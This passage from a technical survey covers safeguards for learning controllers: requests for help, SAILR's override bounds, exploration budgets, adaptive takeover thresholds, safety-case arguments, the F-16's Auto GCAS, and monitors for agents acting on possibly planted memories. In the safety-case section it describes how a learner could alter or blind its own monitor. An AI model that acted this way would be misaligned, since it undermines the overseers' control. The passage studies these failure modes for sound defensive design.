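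Later work has focused on reducing the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets of options. The builder then calibrates the tuned model as usual, so the guarantee still holds. The paper reports substantially fewer requests for help than with earlier fine-tuning methods, including in trials on a real robot with tasks unlike those used for tuning and calibration. Those trials are encouraging evidence of robustness, but the guarantee does not cover them because it assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones.

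KnowNo also has to score every possible action, which Piatrashyn and colleagues note can take too much computation when there are many. ReDAct scores only the action that the small model proposes, but it has no guarantee about errors.

### When a confident agent is wrong

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues needs the distance between the current state and the states where the mentor has already given an answer, which none of these signals measures. Perplexity reflects the probability a model assigns to its own words, and that probability can be high even in a situation unlike any the model has encountered. With local generalisation, a mistake in a familiar state can do only limited harm, but low perplexity provides no such limit.

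The signal in ReDAct is also only moderately good at finding errors. In a test on 2,411 recorded steps, an incorrect step had a higher perplexity than a correct one in about 68 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent by chance. GPT-5.2 labelled the steps and also served as the larger model, so the labels may share its blind spots. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) describe an older experiment in which GPT-4 checked plans for stacking blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Newer models should judge better, but people or a formal checker should check a sample of the labels.

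Many requests for help in the household tasks came too late to serve as a safeguard. They clustered towards the end of episodes because the small model became less certain as a failing attempt went on. Late requests are harmless when failure means running out of steps, but with the two valves, the learner would be most uncertain when the plant was already flooding.

The larger model, GPT-5.2, also falls short of the mentor that the theories assume. It failed more than a fifth of the household tasks, and nobody has shown that it avoids irreversible mistakes. The small model's weights don't change in response to the answers, so there is no reason to expect it to need less help over time, whereas in the theories each answer makes some later questions unnecessary.

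Conformal prediction comes closer to a usable guarantee, but it limits the average error only on familiar kinds of task, while Plaut and colleagues want a learner to ask for help because a task is unfamiliar. Samani and Atkeson likewise argue that tests of language models estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested. For errors that matter even when rare, they recommend an independently verified mechanism that can block the action.

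A builder can still use uncertainty signals to reduce ordinary mistakes with a reasonable number of requests for help. The agent should have to ask before any action that cannot be undone, such as deleting records or opening an unlabelled valve, however confident it is. That rule covers only the irreversible actions someone has thought to list. For the rest, the builder can stage unfamiliar and dangerous situations in a simulator and count how often the agent acts without asking.

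## What the advisor costs in performance, and how to reduce the cost

A safeguard that steps in before harm occurs also blocks some harmless actions. The builder sees the result as a lower return, which combines three losses, and a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

### Forbidden behaviour, interrupted work and slower learning

Suppose a warehouse robot could make 60 deliveries an hour by cutting across a loading bay. Its backup policy is not guaranteed to stop it in time there, so the monitor keeps the robot out, and the best other route allows only 50. The robot loses ten deliveries an hour because the advisor forbids the faster route, and more training cannot recover them while that rule is in place.

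On the longer route, the monitor overrides the robot 12 times an hour, and each time the backup holds it still for 25 seconds. These stops take up five minutes of every hour, enough time for about four deliveries. The robot can make up most of those deliveries by learning to avoid overrides.

The robot may also need 300 hours of practice to reach its best performance, where an unprotected robot would need 200. This loss ends when training does, and it isn't inevitable. The four-legged robots in *SAFTER* learned faster with a recoverability filter than without one.

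A builder with a simulator can measure each loss separately. For the first, the builder trains a policy without the monitor, checks that it does acceptably little harm, and then runs it with the monitor recording but not acting. The share of runs in which the monitor would have stepped in shows how much good behaviour the rule excludes. For the second, the builder compares the reward earned during overrides with that earned just before them. For the third, the builder compares learning curves with and without the advisor. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that learning speed can be compared fairly only between agents that have kept to the safety limit, because an agent that ignores the limit may well learn quickly.

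### SAILR: comparing the proposal's risk with the backup's

The loss from forbidden behaviour has a precise upper limit in the work of Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their method, SAILR, starts from an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state if the machine takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on. (The risk is discounted, so later harm counts for less.) The monitor overrides the learner when

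Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

where μ is the backup policy, Q̄(s, μ) is the risk if the backup acts straight away, and η is a threshold that the builder chooses.

Suppose η is half a percentage point and the backup's own risk in the current state is 2 per cent. The monitor allows a proposal with a risk of 2.3 per cent and overrides one with a risk of 3 per cent. If a car is already skidding and the backup would fail nine times in ten, the monitor also allows any proposal that is no riskier than the backup. A monitor with an absolute limit of, say, 5 per cent would override every proposal in the skid, even though its backup is unlikely to help. Wagener and colleagues prefer the relative rule for this reason.

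The rule also requires less of the backup policy, which must be safe when run from the machine's starting states but not from every state. If η is zero and the risk estimates are exact, the protected learner is at least as safe as the backup policy would have been from the same starting state.

### An override that ends the episode

SAILR trains the learner on a substitute problem. When the monitor overrides an action, the backup policy takes over the real machine, but the learner's record of the episode ends at the action it proposed, with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a crashed machine earns 0, so an override scores lower than a crash.

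This avoids the ambiguity about overridden actions, because what the backup did next is never recorded as a result of the learner's proposal. It also turns a problem with a safety constraint into an ordinary one, so the builder can use any standard learning algorithm.

The substitute problem works only if the monitor always leaves the learner at least one allowed action. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point by entering a narrow passage, where the monitor then blocks every action it could take. With γ at 0.99, the discounted penalty is 0.99 points, so entering is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 points. Staying outside is worth nothing, so the learner enters. If the builder later removes the advisor, the robot will crash in the passage every time. A larger penalty would fix this case, but a longer passage would delay that penalty and so discount it further.

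The relative rule prevents such traps as long as the learner can take every action the backup can. In any state, the learner's action with the lowest estimated risk is then no riskier than the backup's choice, so the monitor never blocks it. If the backup can do something the learner cannot, such as cutting the power with an external switch, the builder has to check separately that the learner has an acceptable action wherever an override might occur.

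### How much the best policy can lose

The first of SAILR's two bounds concerns reward:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε.

V is the expected return from the start. π̂ is the learned policy, running without its advisor, and π* is any policy the builder wants to compare it with, such as the best one that meets the safety requirement. P is the probability that the monitor would override π* at some point, again with later steps counting for less. ε is how far the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the substitute problem.

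With γ at 0.99, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If the monitor would override the best policy in 1 per cent of cases (P) and the learner solves the substitute problem perfectly, the learned policy loses at most 2 points. If P is 10 per cent, it may lose up to 20. At 50 per cent the bound is 100, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100 points.

The bound comes from the substitute problem, where π* earns its usual reward until an override, then loses at most 100 points of later reward and 1 point as a penalty. Its return there is therefore at least V(π*) − 101P. The learned policy comes within ε of the best return in that problem, and its return in the real one is no lower, since real episodes continue after an override and carry no penalty. The loss is therefore at most 101P + ε. Wagener and colleagues round 101 up to 200 to get the simpler formula.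 With the unrounded figure, overrides account for at most 1.01 points of the loss when P is 1 per cent. When P is 50 per cent, the learned policy is still guaranteed about half of the best policy's return if that return is close to 100.

Either way, the loss is proportional to P, which depends on the monitor and its backup, not on the learning algorithm. More training can reduce ε but does not change the first term.

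### How safe the learner is without its advisor

The second bound limits the risk of the learned policy after the builder has removed the advisor:

risk of π̂ ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε.

The first term is the backup's estimated risk from the start. σ measures how much the estimate may understate the risk from one step to the next, and is zero when the estimate is exact or cautious.

The same ε now adds to a probability. A learner that falls 1 point short of the best return, out of a possible 100, has done very well by most standards. But its ε is 1, so the bound allows a risk of 100 per cent. To add no more than 1 percentage point of risk, the learner would have to come within 0.01 points of the best return.

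Raising the penalty for an override from 1 point to C points reduces the last term of the safety bound to ε/C, but changes the reward bound to (C + 100)P + ε. With C at 100, a shortfall of 1 point adds at most 1 percentage point of risk, while the first term of the reward bound roughly doubles, from 101P to 200P. Large penalties also make returns vary more between episodes, which makes learning harder, so ε may grow.

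The threshold matters just as much. When γ is 0.99, the middle term is 100(σ + η), so even a threshold of 0.0001 adds 1 percentage point to the permitted risk.

### What the experiments showed

In one of two simulated tasks, a point-like robot earns reward for racing round a circle of radius 5 but must stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it cannot follow the whole circle. The backup policy brakes to a standstill. In the other task, a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah earns reward for speed but must keep one of its links between 0.4 and 1 unit above the ground. Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with three methods that learn under a safety constraint, only one of which also filters the learner's actions.

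On the point robot, every version of SAILR earned more reward than the other methods, committed fewer violations during training, and was safer once the advisor was removed. On the half-cheetah, SAILR committed orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods and earned about as much reward as CPO, a standard constrained method.

In one version of the half-cheetah experiment, a simple monitor predicted the link's height only one step ahead. It allowed no violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without it. The likely reason is a trap like the narrow passage, since a one-step forecast may detect danger only when no good action is left. With a monitor that planned 16 steps ahead, the learned policy was safe on its own, but each run took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

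The risk estimate was the other weak point. When the monitor's model used half the point robot's true mass and its cost function counted only actual violations, violations kept accumulating and the learned policy deteriorated. Making the cost rise gradually as the robot neared the boundary fixed most of this, because the monitor then stepped in sooner.

The theorem contributes little to these results. The version with a neural-network risk estimate used a threshold of 0.08, and the planning version used 0.2. Dividing these thresholds by 1 − γ gives 8 and 20, on a scale where 1 means certain harm.

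### Letting more good behaviour through

P is zero if the best policy is perfectly safe, the backup is the safest policy possible, the risk estimate is exact and η is zero. Every action of the best policy then leads to a state from which the backup could also avoid all harm, so the monitor measures no added risk and never intervenes. Wagener and colleagues prove more generally that, among rules of this type that achieve the best possible safety with η at zero, the one built on the safest backup restricts the learner least.

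In practice, a builder can move gradually in that direction. With several backup policies, the monitor can score each action by the lowest of their estimated risks and, when it overrides, carry out the action with the lowest score. This might let the warehouse robot enter the loading bay if a second backup can swerve where the first can only brake. The builder can also update the risk estimate with data from overrides, or use a monitor such as gatekeeper, which left the main controller in charge for more steps than a shield did.

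Newer training methods, such as those in *RECREG* and *SAFTER*, learn more from each override than SAILR, which treats all blocked proposals alike and learns nothing from the action carried out instead. The mixed effects of *SAFTER*'s penalty for corrections suggest that the penalty in SAILR's substitute problem may also have drawbacks. The newer methods can reduce the second and third losses, but they cannot teach the warehouse robot to use a loading bay that its monitor blocks it from entering.

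### A budget for exploration

Some plants already have a safe expert that performs acceptably, and the builder worries that a learner will do much worse for months before it does better. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) limits how far such a learner can fall behind. In its setting, which has no states, the learner repeatedly chooses among several options, one of which is the existing default. The learner's total expected reward so far must always be at least 1 − α times what the default would have received.

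Suppose the default earns 10 points per episode, α is 10 per cent and the worst an episode can earn is 0. After ten episodes the total must be at least 90. The learner can meet this by following the default nine times and exploring once, even if that episode earns nothing. In the long run, it can explore in one episode out of ten.

The budget allows more exploration as the learner finds out more. If it knows that a new option earns at least 8, it can use that option in half of all episodes. Once it has a policy that earns 12, each episode adds 3 points to the reserve, so three good episodes make up for one that earns nothing. With the default, that would take nine episodes.

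The learner doesn't know what an untried option earns, so it keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each option. It picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, then uses the pessimistic estimates to check whether its total reward would stay above the limit. If not, it takes the default, which builds up a margin for later exploration. Wu and colleagues prove that this learner stays within the budget with high probability, and that the extra regret grows only logarithmically with time. The extra regret is inversely proportional to the budget α, so halving α about doubles the regret from delayed learning.

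*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to problems with states. The learner commits to a policy for a whole episode, and must make a pessimistic estimate of the policy's reward before it is allowed to try it. The paper's regret bounds show that the learner still eventually does as well as an unrestricted one despite the budget. The algorithms keep counts for individual states and actions, so they suit small problems but not tasks like controlling a robot from camera images.

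A performance budget protects only the total. In the example, the one episode in ten that earns 0 might be the one in which the robot drives off the table. A larger penalty for disasters doesn't change this. If a disaster counts as −1,000 points, a learner that has one disaster in n episodes stays within the budget when 10(n − 1) − 1,000 is at least 9n, which holds from the 1,010th episode onwards. A careful learner would follow the default until then, after which one disaster would still be within the budget. The calculation also assumes that the plant survives to the next episode. A budget can therefore supplement a hard override by limiting lost production, but it cannot replace the override.

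### Departing from the baseline only where data support it

A builder may also have years of records from the existing controller and not want to explore at all. The learner may then overrate an action because the records contain only a few examples of it, which happened to turn out well.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) addresses this with an algorithm that counts how often each action was recorded in each state. If the count is below a chosen threshold, the new policy copies the old controller's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those that meet the threshold.

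Suppose that in a certain state the old controller chose forward, left and right with probabilities 0.6, 0.38 and 0.02, and the records contain 300, 190 and 10 examples of these actions. With a threshold of 50 examples, right is too rare to judge, so the new policy keeps its probability at 0.02. If left has a higher estimated return than forward, left gets the remaining 0.98 and forward gets 0. A second version lets the learner reduce the probability of a rare action but never raise it, and would choose left every time. Laroche and colleagues found this version more effective in practice, though their proof covers the first.

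The proof guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy does at least as well as the old one, apart from an error that shrinks as the threshold rises. A very high threshold strengthens this guarantee but makes the improvement negligible, because the new policy then copies the old one almost everywhere.

"At least as well" again refers to average return. If turning left causes a disaster once in a thousand times, there is about a 95 per cent chance that 50 examples will contain no disaster, so the action would probably pass the threshold and look harmless. Counts of this size support claims about ordinary performance but hardly any about rare harm. The first version also preserves any rare mistakes the old controller made.

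### Withdrawing the advisor as the learner improves

An advisor that keeps control of part of a task limits the reward the learner can get there. The failed attempt to fade out the safe controller in AdaLam showed that withdrawing it too early is dangerous. A better plan is to withdraw the controller in steps, with each step depending on how safely the learner acts on its own.

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues first trained an advisor, called the guide, in a simulator where accidents did no harm. Without information about the later task, the guide learned to keep safety costs low while moving around as much as possible, so that it would lead the learner to varied places. The learner then had to reach goals on a map with hazards. Each unsafe contact added 1 to the safety cost, and the expected cost per episode had to stay below a limit.

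One study compared two ways for a guide and a learner to share control. The first reduced the guide's share at a fixed rate during training. The second, called control-switch, let the learner start every episode and gave the guide control from the first unsafe contact until the episode ended. Under control-switch, the learner keeps more control as it learns to avoid unsafe contact, so no one has to set a schedule.

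Across ten runs on each of three tasks, control-switch kept the average cost below the limit throughout training, while the fixed timetable broke the limit on the two harder tasks. Some sharing of control was necessary. In a variant where the guide chose every action, training was safe, but the learner never found the best safe policy because it saw only what the guide did. In another, the learner chose every action and ended up with a good policy, but it broke the limit early in training.

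The learner also received a bonus for actions that the guide would probably have taken. The weight of this bonus rose when the learner's costs were too high and fell as they came under control. With a constant weight, or one that fell on a fixed schedule, the learner was just as safe but improved more slowly.

Control-switch is still not a backup policy in the sense used here, because the guide takes over only after the first unsafe contact. That may be acceptable when a robot brushes against a vase and the safety limit applies to a whole episode, but it would be useless for a robot at the edge of a table. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide which is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task, provided that the simulator reproduces the safety costs and its safety limit is at least as strict as the real one. The theorem covers only the guide acting alone, not the learner that acts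 before it.

### A threshold that adapts

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) applies a similar switch to motorway driving. It measures danger with a cost based on the time gap to nearby vehicles. The cost is zero when the gap is at least 1.2 seconds and rises to 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, a 1.2-second gap is 24 metres, so a car 18 metres away produces a cost of 0.25. When the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the advisor drives for the rest of the episode.

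After every 4,000 steps, the method adjusts the threshold:

τ ← τ + κ (r* − r),

within fixed limits, where r is the recent share of steps driven by the advisor, r* is a target share and κ is 0.5. If the target is 5 per cent and the advisor drove 3 per cent of the time, τ rises by 0.01 and the learner gets a little more freedom.

| Policy, in medium traffic | Average reward | Share of episodes with a crash | Average speed |
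|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 30.37 | 0.01 | 18.82 m/s |
| Learner before training | 16.29 | 0.75 | 20.26 m/s |
| Learner trained with a fixed takeover rule | 46.99 | 0.06 | 19.27 m/s |
| Learner trained with the adaptive threshold | 47.34 | 0.01 | 21.80 m/s |

The learner finished with 56 per cent more reward than its advisor and the same reported crash rate. The advisor was easy to beat on reward because it had trained without the task's reward, so nothing in its training encouraged it to head for the target lane. The crash rates are rounded to the nearest hundredth, so the learner's true rate in these tests could be nearly three times the advisor's and still look the same in the table. The comparison with the fixed rule is more informative. The adaptive threshold barely changed the reward but cut crashes from 6 per cent of episodes to 1 per cent.

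In another test, Huang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from a Californian motorway around the learner's car. The learner's crash rate rose to 9 per cent, while the competing methods crashed in 10 to 39 per cent of episodes. The replayed cars could not brake for the learner's car, which may explain part of the increase. Huang and colleagues reported no result for the advisor alone in this test, so it doesn't show whether the learner had become less safe than the policy it replaced.

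The formula for τ can keep raising the threshold even if the learner drives exactly as before. Once the advisor's share falls below the target, the threshold rises, which leads to fewer takeovers. The share then falls again, and the threshold keeps rising until it reaches its upper limit. The formula itself therefore causes part of the decline in takeovers. The upper limit on τ is the real safeguard, so the builder should set it from the distance the car needs to avoid a collision. It would also be wise to raise τ only when crashes and near misses, counted by a fixed standard, have become rarer.

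The paper's theorem cannot replace such checks. It bounds the difference in return between the advisor and the mixture of advisor and learner, but Huang and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee steady improvement or safety. The bound is also very loose. If γ is 0.99, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the learner gives every action a probability of at least 1 per cent, the bound is informative only if takeovers remove about 99.7 per cent of the disagreement between the two policies.

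### Overriding only when the advisor's action is worth more

A learner cannot outperform its advisor if every departure from the advisor's habits leads to an override. A takeover rule like the one in Peng and colleagues' driving simulator blocks actions the expert would rarely take, whether they are better or worse than what the expert would usually do.

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) describes a rule based on value instead of resemblance. The advisor first acts alone, and the data from this period are used to train an estimate of the value of different actions. While the learner trains, it and the advisor both propose an action in each state, and the estimate determines which one the machine carries out. The method does not require the advisor to be optimal.

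Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and the advisor proposes to stay there, which has an estimated value of 20 points. If the learner proposes to overtake, with an estimated value of 30, it keeps control. If it proposes to drive a metre from the lorry's bumper, with an estimated value of 5, the advisor takes over. Because the learner keeps control whenever its action has the higher estimate, a mediocre advisor no longer limits its reward. Kosoy's theory of mentors gets a similar result by a different method. The learner can approach the best reward even if its mentor only sometimes takes a best action.

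The estimate has to be accurate for actions the advisor seldom took, which are the ones with the least data. Value also combines reward and harm in a single number. If overtaking earns 30 points 99 times out of 100 and ends in a crash worth −500 points the other time, its average value is 24.7, still more than staying behind the lorry. The rule would therefore let the learner overtake, even though it would crash about once in every hundred attempts.

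SAILR's comparison of risks would catch this. If staying behind the lorry is nearly free of risk and the threshold is a tenth of a percentage point, an action with a 1 per cent chance of a crash leads to an override whatever its reward. A builder can first use the risk test to decide which actions the learner may take at all, then use the value test to decide whose proposal to follow among the rest. As the learner improves, the builder can relax the value test and leave the risk test as it is.

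## Arguing that the whole system is safe

Before a protected learner is deployed, someone who did not build it should check that it is safe. The builder has to give this assessor a written argument whose main claim is precise enough to be proved wrong. For example, the builder might claim that, on the dry floor of one warehouse, the car has at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wall in 10,000 steps, rather than just that "the car is safe". With a check every half second, 10,000 steps take about 83 minutes.

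### Five supporting claims

The main claim holds only if five others do.

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor is safe wherever it receives control | A proof or calculation of its recoverable states, and trials that start at their edge | A handover outside those states, or a hazard the designer left out |
| The monitor detects danger in time | A proof of its decision rule, measured sensor errors and computing times, and staged near misses | A sensor that overestimates distances, or a check that finishes late |
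| The switch works | Repeated handovers under full load, some with the learner's program frozen or crashed | A stuck actuator, or a computer whose failure disables both controllers |
| The model of the system is accurate enough | Measurements of the real machine at its worst, with a margin for what they miss | Worn brakes, a wet floor or a heavier load |
| The learner cannot alter the other parts | Separate hardware or permissions, and testers' failed attempts to get around them | Write access to a threshold, or influence over the data the monitor reads |

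The assessor also has to check that the claims are consistent with each other. A proof that the backup can stop the car from certain states is no use if the monitor hands over control in other states. This could happen if two programs use different values for the car's weight. Delays matter too, because if the switch takes 0.2 seconds longer than the designer assumed, a car moving at 2.25 metres per second travels another 45 centimetres before it starts to brake.

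One fault can invalidate several claims at once. A Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, and many asked whether an automatic collision-avoidance system would have saved the pilot. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against assuming that it would have. The system relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it cannot act if that computer has failed. Hobbs and colleagues suggest monitoring the safeguard itself, for example by checking that each component sends a regular signal and that sensor readings fall within a reasonable range. A learner is poorly prepared to take over when the safeguard fails, because it has had little practice in the states where the safeguard used to override it.

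The fifth claim needs special attention when the main controller learns. Some training methods let the learner influence its own safeguard. In AutoSafe, for example, the learner's network chooses how late the backup's influence begins. The assessor should list every number that training can change and confirm that the proof holds for every value each number could take. A learner can also affect a monitor without changing its code. If a robot earns more reward when it drives fast through dust, and the dust blinds the monitor's range finder, training will favour behaviour that disables the monitor, although nobody intended this.

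### When the model is wrong

The 6.1-metre rule in the earlier braking example assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 0.5 metres per second squared. Suppose worn pads have reduced this by 20 per cent, to 0.4. A car just over 6.1 metres from the wall still passes the check, so the monitor lets it accelerate for half a second. It is then 5.06 metres from the wall and moving at 2.25 metres per second, but it needs 2.25² / (2 × 0.4), or about 6.3 metres, to stop. It hits the wall at about 1 metre per second. The rule would need to require about 7.4 metres to be safe with these brakes.

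As in the wet road example, the proof is still valid but describes a car with better brakes. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using a model that covers a range of possible behaviour. If tests show that the brakes deliver a deceleration between 0.4 and 0.5, the builder can use 0.4 throughout. A car with good brakes will then keep about 1.3 metres further from the wall than it needs to. The builder can also have the car measure its deceleration at every stop, and take it out of service if the figure drops below 0.4.

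The range is another assumption that needs evidence. If the engineers tested the brakes only on a dry floor, the argument doesn't cover a wet one.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose the monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a fatal mistake at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

For 10,000 steps this is about 63 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the chance per step has to be about 1 in a million.

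Such a small risk is hard to confirm by testing. If a system has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without failing is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A perfect record therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so confirming a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Civil aviation is stricter still, and classes a failure as extremely improbable only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. To demonstrate this by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for some 340,000 years without a failure.

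These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand runs past the same parked pallet are weak evidence about a pallet somewhere else. Results from one version of the learner may also not apply to the next, which may approach the wall more often or from a different angle. A proof that holds for any learner still applies when the learner changes, so a good safety argument relies on a proof for the decision rule and uses trials to measure things like braking and delay.

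### From a tolerance per step to an overall bound

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines these concerns in one method. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the machine's recorded movements, and the model's uncertainty is larger where data are sparse.

Like other shields, this one simulates the learner's action followed by the backup policy, but it surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with high probability. The learner may take the action only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the backup's terminal region.

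The builder gives each step t a tolerance εₜ, the permitted chance that the machine could not return safely to the terminal region. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. The total risk is therefore at most

ε = ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T.

In the paper's experiment with a simulated hopping robot, the tolerance was 1 in 10,000 and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the theorem limits the total risk of an unsafe episode to 10 per cent. For the car's 10,000 steps, limiting the total risk to 1 per cent would require a tolerance of 1 in a million.

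If a machine runs indefinitely, the tolerance for each step has to keep shrinking. With the sequence suggested in the paper and a total tolerance of 1 per cent, the tolerance for a single step is about 1 in 100 billion after 10,000 steps. The shield would then have to rely on the Gaussian process's predictions about events 6.7 standard deviations from the mean, which no realistic amount of data could confirm.

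The theorem assumes that the machine starts in the terminal region and that the backup can keep it there whatever the disturbances. The paper takes this region as given, although calculating it requires some knowledge of how the machine moves. A second theorem links the ellipsoids to the real machine. It assumes that small changes in state or action have limited effects, that prediction errors stay within a bound that depends on the model's uncertainty, and that the true distribution of future states is close to normal. The bound on prediction errors holds only with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 5 per cent, the bound on total risk rises from ε to about ε plus 5 percentage points, however small the builder makes the tolerances.

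The size of the ellipsoids also needs checking. The paper calculates it from a one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. This is correct for the chance of crossing one straight boundary at one moment, but in two dimensions the state has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside an ellipse of that size. A real safe set may also have several boundaries, and the machine could cross one at any moment on the backup's path. An assessor should therefore recalculate the risk for the whole path before accepting the bound.

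At the end of training, the shielded learner had a perfect measured safety record on all ten simulated tasks. Early in training, however, it sometimes left the safe set because the Gaussian process had too little data. The guarantee holds only once the model is accurate enough, so a builder should collect the first data under the backup policy alone or in a simulator. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for survival, but the learner never controlled it. The paper attributes this to the quality of the backup and the small region in which its designers could verify it.

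### Automatic recovery in the F-16

The best-known field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffered terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear. Auto GCAS works like a shield, with a backup policy simple enough for any pilot to understand.

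Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. It must also stay inactive if a part it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

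This last rule is the opposite of a shield's default, which is for the backup to take over whenever a check fails or runs out of time. Each default is reasonable in its setting, because the F-16 has a trained pilot who is usually conscious, while a shield protects a machine from a learner nobody has reason to trust. If a learner replaced the pilot, the designers would have to reconsider what should happen after a sensor failure.

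The engineers also took great care to avoid nuisance activations, which are interventions when an alert pilot would still have had time to act. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery could clear the ground. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. One pilot in a later study thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. These findings do not give the rate of nuisance activations in service.

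The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved since the F-16 received the system in 2014, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The most recent confirmed save in that count was in July 2020, and the article predates summer 2022, so the total may have risen since. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

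These saves are strong evidence that automatic recovery works on real aircraft, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not. The system protects only against hitting the ground. Wetsig reports that mid-air collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, and the research laboratory has developed a separate system to prevent both kinds of accident.

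None of these saves involved a learner. The mechanism would work the same way with one, but the success record might not be as good, because a learner could need rescuing far more often. If a backup succeeds in 98 of every 100 takeovers, a pilot who needs it once in a career has a 2 per cent chance of a crash. A learner that triggers it 200 times has about a 98 per cent chance of at least one crash, assuming the failures are independent. This will soon matter in practice, because DARPA, the US military's research agency, plans to test several AI agents in live flight on modified F-16s, which were already flying autonomy tests in June 2026.

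### A standard, and a learner in a cooling plant

Aircraft engineers can also follow ASTM International's standard F3269, which sets out a practice for using run-time assurance to keep complex aircraft functions within safe limits. The architecture assumes that nobody has fully verified the complex function, so that function can be a learned controller but doesn't have to be. The standard helps a builder decide which parts to separate and what evidence to collect. Following it does not prove that a particular backup can recover from a particular state, so the assessor still needs the calculations and measurements.

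Google's data centre cooling is an early industrial case that did involve a learner. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), neural networks predicted how possible settings would affect energy use and chose the most efficient ones that met the safety limits. The plant's own control system checked these settings again before applying them, and operators could return the plant to its ordinary rules at any time. The system cut cooling energy by about 30 per cent on average.

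The energy saving shows that a learner can be useful under such checks, but it is not evidence about rare failures. Cooling is also relatively easy to make safe, because the existing rules were a safe expert with a long record. A building usually warms up slowly enough for someone to notice a bad setting and reverse it, whereas a car 6 metres from a wall does not leave time for that.

### When nobody has defined the safe set

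The argument is much harder to make for general-purpose agents, which are language-model programs that use software tools for many kinds of task. One inequality defines the safe set for the car, but nobody can write a similar condition for an agent told to tidy up a company's accounts, because whether a change does harm depends on contracts, laws and what other people expect.

Stopping may not be safe either. Suppose an agent is moving a traveller to a different hotel. It cancels the old booking, and a monitor stops it before it can make the new one. The traveller now has nowhere to sleep, even though either booking would have been fine. A better design would make the new booking first, so that the traveller would have a room whenever the agent stopped. Databases have a similar safeguard called a transaction, which either completes a group of changes or undoes them all. Where the builder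 can arrange tasks in one of these ways, stopping becomes a usable backup policy. But a transaction can't recall an email or recover money that someone has already spent.

### A test of acting only when the evidence is sufficient

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, August 2026) proposes a monitor for agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. In one example, an agent has to delete temporary files and send a message saying that it has finished. Its memory lists a folder as disposable and an address as approved, but the folder may now hold shared results, or the address may be false.

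The monitor treats each possibility as a "world", an account of the facts that affect safety. It scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence and discards those that score above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past cases, much as it does for KnowNo, so that the true world is kept with a probability of at least 1 − α. The agent may take an action only if it is safe in every remaining world. In the example, deletion is unsafe in one world and sending is unsafe in another, so the agent may do neither yet. It can run a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, to rule out a world. If no check is worth running, the agent waits, asks a person or gives up.

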